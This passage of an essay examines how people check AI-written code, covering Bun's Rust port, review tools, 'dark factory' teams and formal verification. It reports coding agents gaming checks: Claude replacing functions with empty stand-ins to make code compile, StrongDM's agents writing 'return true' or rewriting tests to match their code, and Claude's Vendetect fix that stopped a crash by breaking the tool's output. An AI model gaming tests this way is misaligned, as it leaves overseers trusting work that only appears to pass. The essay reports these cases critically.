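The translation was longer than the original. By July, Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust, although this count may include comments, which the Zig figure leaves out. Reading them would take

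$$\frac{780{,}000}{400} = 1{,}950 \text{ hours}$$

or about 49 working weeks of 40 hours. Someone who read for eight hours on each of the 11 days would get through 35,200 lines, less than 5% of the total. A reader twice as fast would still cover only 9%. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so every minute of writing produced more than three hours of reading.

Sumner read "a lot of the code" next to the original, but he relied mainly on other checks. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks, and Sumner reports that none were skipped or deleted. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the changed lines and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have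 freed the same memory twice.

Sumner spent much of his time supervising this process. When he kept seeing the same mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage, for example, Claude got code to compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins.

These checks missed at least 19 faults that the old version did not have, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line of Zig added a file to a list and checked the file's position in the same expression. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of released versions, so it also left out the step that added the file. The program worked in developers' test versions but failed in released ones. Someone comparing the two lines could easily have missed the fault, because the difference is in how the languages treat them.

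Another fault was much easier to see. Claude had set a limit to 64, under a comment that described the value as a placeholder. This cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded that number. A person who read the line would probably have asked about it, but neither the tests nor the AI reviewers prevented the merge.

Nineteen faults in 780,000 lines is a very low rate, about one for every 41,000 lines. The count includes only faults found by early July, before the Rust version's full release. Still, the code was already in wide use. Claude Code had been running on it since mid-June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Sumner also lists improvements, including fixes for 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

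The port was an unusually favourable case for merging code that nobody had fully read. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, argues that a team needs an extremely robust set of tests and an engineer who knows the code very well. A translation also comes with a nearly complete specification, since the old program shows what the new one should do. Claude followed the original so closely that, according to Sumner, anyone who understands the Zig code can understand the Rust, so the team kept what Naur would call its theory of the program. A new feature has no earlier version to check the code against, and the team's existing theory doesn't cover it.

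### What becomes of accepted code

Most accepted code is not a translation, and somebody eventually has to change it. Two studies seem to contradict each other on how well that goes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, followed 807 open-source repositories that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up in the short term, but the code grew more complex in the long term. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment, developers extended code that others had written with AI. He and colleagues report that the experiment found no sign that the code was harder to maintain.

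Damage that builds up slowly would appear in the Cursor study, which followed whole projects as changes piled up, but not in the experiment, which tested one handover. Likewise, if SlopCodeBench had stopped after one extension, it would have shown only the start of the decline in the agents' code.

The two studies also measured different things. Complexity scores are a poor guide to how well people understand code, so a project's score could rise for some time before the people changing it noticed any difference. A project that grows quickly will often become more complex, whoever writes the code.

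How much of the code the original developers read may also matter. Those in the experiment wrote the code together with an AI and had presumably seen most of it, whereas developers who adopt Cursor for a repository may merge code that nobody has read closely. Finally, developers choose when to adopt a tool. If they do so at the start of a burst of development, some of the increase in speed and complexity would have happened anyway. It is quite possible that a single piece of AI-assisted code is as easy to change as any other code, but that a project made of hundreds of such pieces is harder to change.

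Two other studies that He and colleagues cite fit the less hopeful result. Popescu and colleagues found that code from agents is rewritten more after it is merged, and Xu and colleagues found that the extra maintenance falls on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. In the company's own records, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. If it is, the gains could shrink as today's new projects age.

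*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a more direct comparison, which has no results yet. The study will measure technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. The researchers will take problems that developers solved before 2021, return each project to its state just before the fix, and have agents write their own fixes. They will then use static analysis to compare the two versions. They expect the agents' code to accumulate debt faster.

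The researchers acknowledge an important limit in their design. Each agent will start from code that people wrote, and the researchers will add up the differences to estimate how a project would have developed if agents had done the work. This leaves out the possibility that an agent's awkward decision in March could make its work in June worse, as well as the people who would have had to understand the code in between.

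## What helps a person check code they did not write?

Reviewers who can't read everything closely can use tools that show the code running, point to doubtful lines or check part of the work automatically. Most experiments on these tools are small, and many used models that are now outdated. AI reviewers have improved the fastest and now find most known bugs in public projects, but a person who relies on one may learn little about the code.

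### Watching the code run

A live programming editor shows the values a program computes next to the lines that compute them, and updates them after every edit. In an ordinary editor, a programmer has to add print statements, run the program and match the output to the lines, then repeat this for the AI's next suggestion.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 17 participants, most of them students. Eight had a live display, and the other nine could run the code by pressing a button. In one task, participants got five generated functions that were supposed to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string and, if two pairs tied, return the one that came first alphabetically. None of the five worked correctly. In another task, which used the data-analysis library Pandas, two of the five suggestions were correct.

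Everyone with the live display judged the suggestions accurately. The other group had six failures. In three, the person accepted a faulty letter-pair function, and in the other three, the person ran out of time before working out which Pandas suggestions were right. With so few people, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.206 for each task).

Five of the eight people with the live display found the letter-pair fault by looking at the intermediate values and noticing that several pairs had the same count. Only one person in the other group found it that way. On the Pandas task, people with the display also spent less of their time reading the suggestions (a median of 14%, compared with 30%) and reported less effort and frustration. Ferdowsi and colleagues think the display helped by making it quicker to check how the code behaves, since programmers tend to choose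 the quickest checks.

A live display shows how code behaves only on the inputs that someone supplies. The faulty letter-pair function looks correct if the string contains no tie. As long as `BANK_URL` is defined, the function that fetches customers' balances would also look correct with three ordinary customers, but adding a fourth whose account doesn't exist would make a zero appear next to the `except` clause. The programmer would also need a stand-in for the bank, because the editor reruns the code after every edit and would otherwise call the real bank each time.

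### Highlighting doubtful code

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so an editor can highlight the unlikely ones. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens that people were likely to change. They counted a token as likely to change if at least four of the six programmers who repaired that piece of code had edited it. They counted a token as unlikely if its probability was below 0.694, a cut-off chosen so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

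Thirty employees of a technology company then each repaired three short programs written by Codex, with ten minutes for each program. One program had no highlighting, and each of the other two had a different kind.

| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Tokens people had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |

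Highlighting unlikely tokens didn't help. People were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the unlikely-token highlights, but the speedup over no highlights was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

Probability is a poor guide to errors partly because harmless choices can also be improbable. A variable may have many good names, for example, so each one is fairly unlikely. One of the programs converted numbers to base 7 and added an unwanted "0" to every result. The probability highlights marked correct words such as `if` and `return` but not the zero, while the only edit-based highlight was on the zero.

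Even with that highlight, some people submitted a faulty fix. Deleting the zero made the program pass all the tests provided, but it still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted this version, as did two of the eleven without highlights. The highlights may not have caused the mistake, but the people who made it with highlights did so sooner, after an average of 6.84 minutes instead of 7.53.

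An everyday highlighting tool wouldn't have repairs of the same code to learn from. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training one on records of how programmers edit suggestions, which would probably be less accurate. Highlights also can't mark missing code. The balance function doesn't store the balances or set a time limit on its calls to the bank, and the tool couldn't highlight either omission.

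### Tests and types

A test can tell a reader what code is supposed to do in fewer lines than the code itself, and running it shows whether the code does that. Here are two tests for the balance function. They use a stand-in for the database, in which a customer called Ana starts with a balance of 250:

```python
def test_new_balance_is_stored():
    db = FakeDatabase({"ana": 250})
    with bank_reply(balance=100):
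        fetch_and_store_balances(["ana"], db)
    assert db.balance("ana") == 100   # fails: nothing was stored

def test_failure_keeps_old_balance():
    db = FakeDatabase({"ana": 250})
    with bank_down():
        fetch_and_store_balances(["ana"], db)
    assert db.balance("ana") == 250   # passes, for the wrong reason
```

The first test shows that the function never stores anything, which is the only reason the second test passes. Once someone adds the storage, the function will overwrite Ana's 250 with a zero when the bank is down, and the second test will fail. A programmer who had written only the second test would have seen it pass and might have concluded that the function handled failures well.

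Tests are weaker evidence when the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests, because it may misread the request in the same way both times. If $p$ is the chance that the code contains a misreading and $r$ is the chance that the tests then share it, the chance that the tests approve the misreading is

$$p \times r$$

Suppose a model misreads the request in 20% of tasks. If someone else writes the tests and independently makes the same mistake 20% of the time, the wrong code passes in 4% of tasks. If the same model writes the tests and repeats its misreading 90% of the time, the wrong code passes in 18% of tasks. These rates are invented, but Richter and Papadakis found that models do tend to settle on one interpretation of a request. The reader can reduce the risk by deciding what results the code should produce before looking at the generated tests.

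Many developers don't review generated tests differently from human-written ones. In a survey reported in *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), 40% of participants said they reviewed generated code differently from human code, but only 25% said so of tests. Those who reviewed tests differently thought generated ones needed stricter checking.

Types help in another way. A type says what kind of value a function accepts or returns, and a type checker compares these statements with the rest of the program without running it. Unlike a test, it doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right input. For the balance function, it would report that `BANK_URL` is undefined. It would accept the zero for a failed lookup, because zero is a perfectly good number. But a programmer could ask for a separate function that begins like this:

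```python
def fetch_balance(customer_id, db) -> float | None:
```

If a function that returns a balance is annotated as returning either a number or `None`, Python's value for "nothing", a reader can tell from that one line that the balance may be missing. The type checker will also report an error if other code adds the result to a total without handling the `None` case. However, the model can still write the function so that it returns zero after a failure, and the checker will not report that.

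Type checkers are good at finding wrong attributes and wrong input types, which made up about 14% of the labels in Tambon and colleagues' catalogue of bugs in AI-generated code. They mostly miss misinterpretations of the prompt and missing corner cases, which made up 36%.

The next table assumes that the live display uses three ordinary customers and a stand-in for the bank:

| Problem in the balance function | Live display | The two tests | Type checker |
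|---|---|---|---|
| It stores nothing | No, it shows only the balances in memory | Yes | No |
| A failure looks like a zero balance | Only if a lookup fails during the run | Yes, once storage works | No |
| `BANK_URL` is undefined | Yes, every balance is zero | Yes, once storage works | Yes |
| A stalled call can wait forever | No | No | No |
| 1,000 customers take 205 seconds | No | No | No |

### Explanations written by a model

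An explanation is most useful when it describes what the code does in a form the reader can compare with the request. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues showed spreadsheet users the code's steps in plain language, which revealed when the code did something other than what the users had asked for.

An explanation that only repeats the request can make wrong code look right. In the experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues, one of the participants who accepted a faulty letter-pair function said that reading its comments was a key reason for choosing it. The function began with a comment about resolving ties alphabetically, but the code didn't do this. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, incomplete comments also raised confidence but not accuracy.

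The name `fetch_and_store_balances` could cause the same problem. A model asked to explain the function might mention storage because of the name, and a reader in a hurry would have no reason to look for the missing line. Asking for a specific prediction is safer, such as what Ana's balance in the database will be if the bank is down. The reader can test that answer, which isn't possible with a phrase like "handles errors gracefully".

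### Keeping the request beside the code

A reviewer who doesn't know what the programmer asked for can't tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, measured how much a task description matters when the reviewer is a model. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 492 generated functions, about half of them faulty. With the description, GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 63.9%. Without it, both were less accurate, worse at repairing faulty functions and more likely to break correct ones.

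This is only indirect evidence about people, and the descriptions were complete puzzle statements, more precise than most prompts. Some practitioners in the study by Khojah and colleagues checked code against a prompt shown in a comment above it, but the researchers didn't measure whether this helped them find faults.

A prompt records only what the programmer asked for. If it doesn't mention failed lookups, a reviewer can't tell from it whether the zero was intended. A short note of the decision would be more useful, such as "If a lookup fails, keep the old balance and report the customer." Anyone comparing the note with line 9 of the function could see the conflict at once. However, someone has to keep such notes up to date, and if the model writes them after the code, they may just describe what the code does.

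### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise other models' code. OpenAI hired contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT to write better critiques.

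In one example, a function should open files only inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked that the file's full path started with those characters. The line reads well, but it would also accept `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`. CriticGPT detected that a similarly named folder would defeat the check.

The researchers compared critiques by contractors, by CriticGPT and by contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments. This is how they ranked on code in which people had already found a bug:

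| Author of the critique | Thoroughness | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | High | Most |
| Both together | About as high as CriticGPT alone | In between |

CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the bugs that contractors had hidden than other contractors did. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries. The researchers acknowledge that better human reviewers surely exist.

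In the teams, people mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they helped more by removing false alarms than by finding extra bugs. The programs were short and none spanned several files, so the results are weak evidence about pull requests from today's agents.

### When the AI reviews first

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an automatic review changes what people find when they review code. Their 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. The developers did some reviews alone and started others from a review by ChatGPT. For the rest, they received a review that listed every planted problem and were told that a machine had written it.

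The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. Those who started from an AI's review reported more faults, but the extra ones were minor. They also focused on the places the review had already flagged, whereas people working alone commented on widely different parts of the code. Even the complete review saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of automatic review made them more confident, perhaps because a list of problems does little to explain the program.

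The narrower focus could reduce the benefit of having several people review the same change. If two people each find half of the faults independently, together they find about 75%. If both focus on the lines flagged by the same automatic review, the second person may find almost nothing new.

A reviewer could avoid this by taking notes before opening the AI's review, but developers may not want to work that way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred to start with an AI review rather than ask the AI for help when they wanted it. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

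### Newer AI reviewers

The models have improved a great deal since these experiments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested review agents on pull requests that had introduced bugs people later found and fixed. An agent succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 71.9% of 1,000 tasks from public projects, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier.

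Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, and 64.2% of those that people had noticed only afterwards. The second figure is especially encouraging because the original review had missed those bugs. But the test counts only the known bugs that an agent finds, so an agent could succeed with one correct comment and four false alarms, and a person would have to sort through all five.

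False alarms were a serious problem with older models. When Cihan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 164 correct functions with their descriptions, it classified only 42% of them as correct.

Agents also did worse on large changes, on bugs that depended on distant parts of a project, and on private company code, where performance dropped by up to 25.5%. They rarely ran any code, and Opus 5 did so in only 9.7% of its steps. Some trusted a misleading comment or pull request description, as a person might. An agent reviewing the balance function would probably flag the broad `except` clause and the missing time limit, but it could easily miss the bank's limit on repeated calls because that limit isn't in the project.

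Reports from companies are mixed. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025), four of the nine developers who tried a review tool for 15 days said it saved them time. Others complained that its comments were wrong or irrelevant, or just explained the code. The tool used small Llama models that are now long out of date.

The largest survey, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), collected 2,590 responses at a multinational software company, alongside 24 interviews. People who used AI for reviews reported no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than people who didn't. The tools may still have helped, since overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to use them.

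### What the person learns

None of these experiments tested how well people understood a program after a second model had reviewed it. The developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues had to read the flagged lines to decide whether each comment was right, so they presumably learned something about those lines, but they had less reason to study the rest of the code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who repeatedly had AI fix or check their code scored lowest on the later quiz, although there were only four of them.

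Suppose an AI reviewer flags a missing time limit in the balance function, and the programmer approves a fix that adds one. The programmer now knows that calls to the bank can stall, but may still not know that the function returns zero when a call fails. If the AI reviewer finds nothing, the programmer learns even less about the code.

Leaving small faults to a model could free people to think about larger ones. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described a shift towards reviewing design and intent, which AI made possible but also harder. They also said that some people took too little responsibility for the code they submitted. A reviewer who understands the design of a change may have much of what Naur meant by a theory of the program, but only if they actually examine the design. Bodkin and colleagues found that the accounts merging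 the most pull requests usually did so with automation, and that people had commented on specific lines in only 3% to 7% of those pull requests. Line comments don't directly measure attention to design, but figures this low give little evidence of close reading.

### JetBrains' framework

JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (October 2026) presents a design for review tools. It starts from the premise that a model's code appears equally confident on every line, so reviewers can't tell where to concentrate. JetBrains' solution, which it calls "trust calibration", is to spend more effort on the riskier parts of a change. The company has a commercial interest in such features.

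The underlying study is by Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*. They held a workshop with 17 practitioners, seven of whom returned to help design a tool. The result has three levels:

- An overview shows diagrams of the change and a walk-through in which a model explains its choices.
- The file level shows which files and lines are risky, along with red, yellow and green lights from an AI "judge". A "security cage" limits what the coding agent can do on the reviewer's computer.
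- The snippet level divides the change into chunks, the smallest groups of edits that can go in together without breaking the program or its tests. Each chunk links to the relevant part of the prompt.

The researchers then showed a video of a prototype to software professionals and surveyed them. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because a language model appeared to have written them. The remaining 43 people, about a third of whom had taken part in the earlier workshops, gave the levels average ratings between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, with snippets rated highest. Of these people, 63% expected to spend less effort on reviews. The survey shows that people like the idea, but nobody used the tool to review code, so it did not test whether the tool helps them find faults.

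Splitting a change into small chunks, each linked to the prompt, is a promising way to help reviewers, who can then check each chunk against what was asked for. Smaller changes are easier for review agents. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* also cites earlier research which found that human reviewers make a larger share of useful comments on smaller changes. But a fault can also come from how chunks interact. For example, one chunk may store a zero when something fails, and another may treat that zero as a real balance.

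There is less evidence that risk markings help. The workshop participants proposed treating lines as risky if people had rarely changed them, but newly generated code has no change history. Many survey respondents wanted colours that showed the model's confidence in each chunk. Similar highlighting of tokens gave no benefit in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, although a newer model's confidence might be more informative.

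The walk-through has the weaknesses of any model-written explanation, and Gullstrand Heander and colleagues warn that a model's account of its reasoning may be invented. They also say that the judge is as opaque as the model that wrote the code, and want the tool to present its verdicts as probabilities. Even then, green lights could draw reviewers away from bugs. If a judge as good as Opus 5 gave a green light to everything its top five comments didn't mention, about 28% of the known bugs in public projects would be in code with a green light, where reviewers would be least likely to look.

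The design does little to show reviewers the code running. The security cage can run checks on a change, and several respondents wanted to see how much of the code the tests covered, but the design doesn't display values live. For the balance function, a well-placed red light might draw attention to the `except` clause, but running the function with the bank switched off would show a reviewer what it did to Ana's balance.

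## Can code go unread, as compiler output does?

Programmers once wrote much of their software in assembly, which closely matches the machine's own instructions. Compilers now produce those instructions, and few programmers ever look at them. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from a software security firm, reports that people at an industry meeting in New York repeatedly argued that source code would likewise go unread. They said some veteran programmers resisted C forty years ago because it gave them less control than assembly, and that resistance to generated code will look just as dated. *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026) similarly argues that each generation of programming has hidden the layer below it, and that only a small share of programmers still work in that lower layer.

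Compilers make mistakes too, so the argument for leaving AI-generated code unread doesn't require models to be perfect. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years feeding random programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes turned valid source into wrong machine code without a warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, treated 1 as larger than 255 in a comparison.

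Programmers don't read compiler output, because their own mistakes are much more common than compiler bugs. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* points out that when a C or Python program misbehaves, the programmer has probably misunderstood the language. If faults in AI-generated code became as rare as compiler bugs, reading it would usually be a waste of time.

### Where the comparison breaks down

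A compiler's input has a defined meaning, and the C standard lists the cases it leaves open. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where a compiler may choose among several options. An English request has no such list. Trail of Bits notes that "add error handling" could mean catching exceptions, checking inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log.

Trail of Bits argues that even exact input leaves room for error. Three leading models translated a C function into Python. The function adds one to a number, and all three models wrote `return n + 1`. C integers have a maximum size and Python's don't, so the two versions differ once the result exceeds that maximum. The example is weak, though, because C allows any result in that case, so the translation is wrong only if the programmer relied on how a particular compiler behaved.

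A defined language also determines what counts as a correct translation. Yang and colleagues compiled each of their random programs with several compilers and compared the outputs. Every program had only one valid meaning, so any difference meant that a compiler had a bug, even if the researchers didn't know what the program should print. But two models that write different programs for the same prompt may both be right. If the bank is down, one version of the function that fetches customers' balances might record a zero while another keeps the old balance, and a programmer can't tell from the prompt which is correct.

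People often object that a model, unlike a compiler, may give a different answer each time. *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, a follow-up to the essay *LLMs are compilers*, replies that engineers have always built systems from unreliable parts. That is fair as far as correctness goes, because a repeatable answer can still be wrong, as when Claude submitted the same mistaken fix to the Astropy library five times out of five.

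Repeatability matters more when a team decides what it can safely delete. A team can delete its compiled program and make it again from the source. If it deletes generated code and keeps only the prompt, running the prompt again may produce a program that behaves differently. The generated code is therefore the only exact record of what the program does, which is why O'Reilly calls source code a "repository of determinism".

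Compiler faults are also easier to repair permanently than a model's faults. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, accepts that all major compilers have bugs. But when someone reports one, the developers can find the faulty lines, correct them and add a test to keep the bug from returning. Nobody can reliably find which of a model's weights, the numbers set by training, caused a wrong line of code. A team can correct that line, but this repairs only one program and requires a person or an agent to read the code.

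### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in everyday language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1979), long before any machine could do it well. He thought formal notation makes programming easier, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary speech. Switching to English would make more work for the machine without necessarily making less for people, he argued, because both would have to work harder to communicate. He guessed that if computers had accepted only natural language from the start, computer scientists would have spent most of their time trying to build a formal system on top of it.

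Dijkstra also suspected that such machines would be as hard to make as to use. This part of his objection has held up less well than the rest, since the machines now exist and people with no training can get working programs from them.

The usual reply is that tests and specifications can settle what English leaves open. "Charge a fee for late books" is vague, but a test can specify a fee of 1.00 for a book four days late. A test settles only the cases it contains, so a team has to keep adding tests or write more general rules. This is close to Dijkstra's prediction that people would start in English and build something formal on top. The reply works, but it moves the need for precision from the program to the tests and specifications, which somebody still has to read.

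### Teams that stopped reading

StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, has made the argument into a rule. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) writes that people on its AI team must not write or review code. He adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room to improve. Willison calls this way of working a "Dark Factory", a term from Dan Shapiro's scale of AI adoption for a team in which nobody looks at the code.

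The team didn't get far until it added tests, but its agents then found ways around them. One shortcut was writing `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing the work. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A model estimates what share of the scenario runs would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real ones.

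This can find problems that reading the code misses. A copy of the bank that refuses too many calls in a row would expose a fault in the balance function that isn't visible in its ten lines. But the copy has to include that limit, and somebody has to think of the scenario. Even then, the model that judges the result may misread the request in the same way as the coding agent. McCarthy's post includes no figures for faults that reached customers.

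OpenAI has tried something similar on an internal product. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that a team of three engineers, later seven, built it in five months without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review is optional, and agents do nearly all the reviewing.

The engineers arranged the repository for agents to read. An agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat or in someone's memory, so the team records such decisions in files next to the code. The agent uses a guide of about 100 lines to find where to look. Automatic checks control which parts of the program may depend on which others, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. Lopopolo accepts that the code doesn't always suit human taste, as long as it is correct, maintainable and clear to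 later agents.

The agents also copied bad patterns already in the code. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up, until it gave agents regular clean-up tasks. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. He also says the loose rules for merging suit a project where corrections are easy, and would be irresponsible where agents produce less. The report is promising, but OpenAI sells Codex and so has an interest in the result. The product also had hundreds of internal users, so OpenAI's own staff would be the first to run into its faults.

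Others reject all or part of the practice. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's rules reverse the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. *Harness Engineering – first thoughts*, a commentary on Lopopolo's post, argues that automatic checks should direct human attention where it matters most, not necessarily remove it.

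A Trail of Bits essay recommends reviewing a model's code as if a junior developer had written it on their first day with the project. It describes a crash in Vendetect, a tool for detecting copied code, on a user's computer. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself and rewrote the function. The crash stopped, but the tool no longer produced results. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the user's computer mishandled. The tool's developer knew that the function never called itself more than a few times, a fact Claude had either missed or discounted.

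The story supports both sides. The project's existing tests failed on Claude's version, so they could have blocked the change without anyone reading it. But they wouldn't have identified the real cause, which the developer found only by going back to the original code and reproducing the crash.

### Code written for machines

If agents do most of the reading, formatting code for people may look wasteful, since it uses tokens and customers usually pay by the token. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, removed spaces, line breaks and indentation wherever a language allowed it, then asked ten models to fill in missing code. Removing the formatting shortened the input by an average of 24.5% and hardly changed accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 79.1% of the tasks with formatting and 80.0% without.

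The savings were smaller in the output, at most about 2.9%, because the models kept adding the usual formatting. Asking for compact code helped GPT-4o, but it led Gemini 1.5 to remove characters that C++ requires, and its success rate in that language fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. These models are old, and the task they were tested on, filling a short gap in code, is much easier than changing a large project.

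Human readers don't have to lose anything here, because software can restore the layout. Pan and colleagues built a tool that does this in 76 milliseconds on average. Restoring a meaningful name after someone has replaced it with `q7` would be much harder, and there is some evidence that models need such names too.

Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, tested this with 200 log messages, the records a program keeps of what it does. One version used plain sentences such as "Payment failed for order #4521: insufficient funds", and another used short codes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same five questions about each:

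| | Plain sentences | Short codes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 8,072 | 6,695 |
| Tokens in the whole session | 18,900 | 31,600 |
| Correct answers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The codes made the file 17% shorter, but the session used 67% more tokens because the model had to work out what the codes meant. Ustynov ran only one session per version, so the exact figures could easily change. He also suggests larger files and fewer layers of abstraction for agents, but he hasn't tested either and warns that they could make the code harder for humans to review.

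*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that medium-sized models broke programs less often when restructuring code that scored well on CodeHealth, a maintainability measure designed around human readers. The difference was not significant for Claude Code. This suggests that clear code helps weaker models, but that teams using stronger agents may have less reason to keep their code clear.

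Some researchers want to change programming languages themselves. *AI Coders Are Among Us* (2024) proposed a grammar designed for models instead of people, to save tokens. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) instead keeps prose, code and checks together for both people and models. Elon Musk has gone further and predicted that programming languages will become obsolete, a view that *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) finds recurring in public debate. By contrast, the experiments by Pan and Ustynov measured small gains and losses within existing languages and text formats.

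### Proof instead of reading

Formal verification comes closest to a compiler's guarantee. Someone writes a specification in a formal language, and a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code meets the specification for every allowed input, not only the tested ones.

This function in Dafny, a language designed for verification, is supposed to return the largest of several late fees:

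```dafny
method Largest(fees: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |fees| > 0     // there is at least one fee
  ensures r in fees       // the result is one of the fees
{
  r := fees[0];           // return the first fee
}
```

The `requires` line states what must be true before the function runs, and the `ensures` line states what will be true afterwards. The first fee is always one of the fees, so the verifier accepts the function. But given 5, 3 and 7, it returns 5. The proof is valid, and the specification is too weak. It needs another line:

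```dafny
  ensures forall x :: x in fees ==> x <= r   // no fee is larger
```

The verifier will now reject the function unless its code finds the largest fee. Someone who reads the specification and agrees with it will know, without reading the code, that any result it returns is right.

A high verification rate therefore means little without the specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that generates Dafny code. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs for the HumanEval problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line. The earlier system checks its expected results when the program runs and was not designed to prove them, so the fault lies in reading "99.1% verified" as "99.1% correct".

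Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to guarantee at least one property from a separate specification. Yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. A likely cause is that some specifications missed part of the request, though the tests can't rule out other causes.

The risk is greater when a model writes the specification after seeing the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs along with the requirements. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was valid and matched the requirement. Some specifications matched the faulty code instead, which would let the verifier approve the mistake.

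A reader can test a specification by checking whether it accepts a wrong answer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes a system that automates this, and its tests exposed wrong specifications for code that the verifier had accepted. In the late-fee example, the test would use 5 as the answer for 5, 3 and 7, which the first specification allows and the corrected one doesn't.

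Models do better when they start from a finished specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) found that models could write code and proofs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language also used for mathematical proofs. The models tested are now more than a year old. Most tasks involved a single function, and a handful of the specifications the researchers inspected were weak enough to allow trivial solutions.

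### A compiler with a model inside

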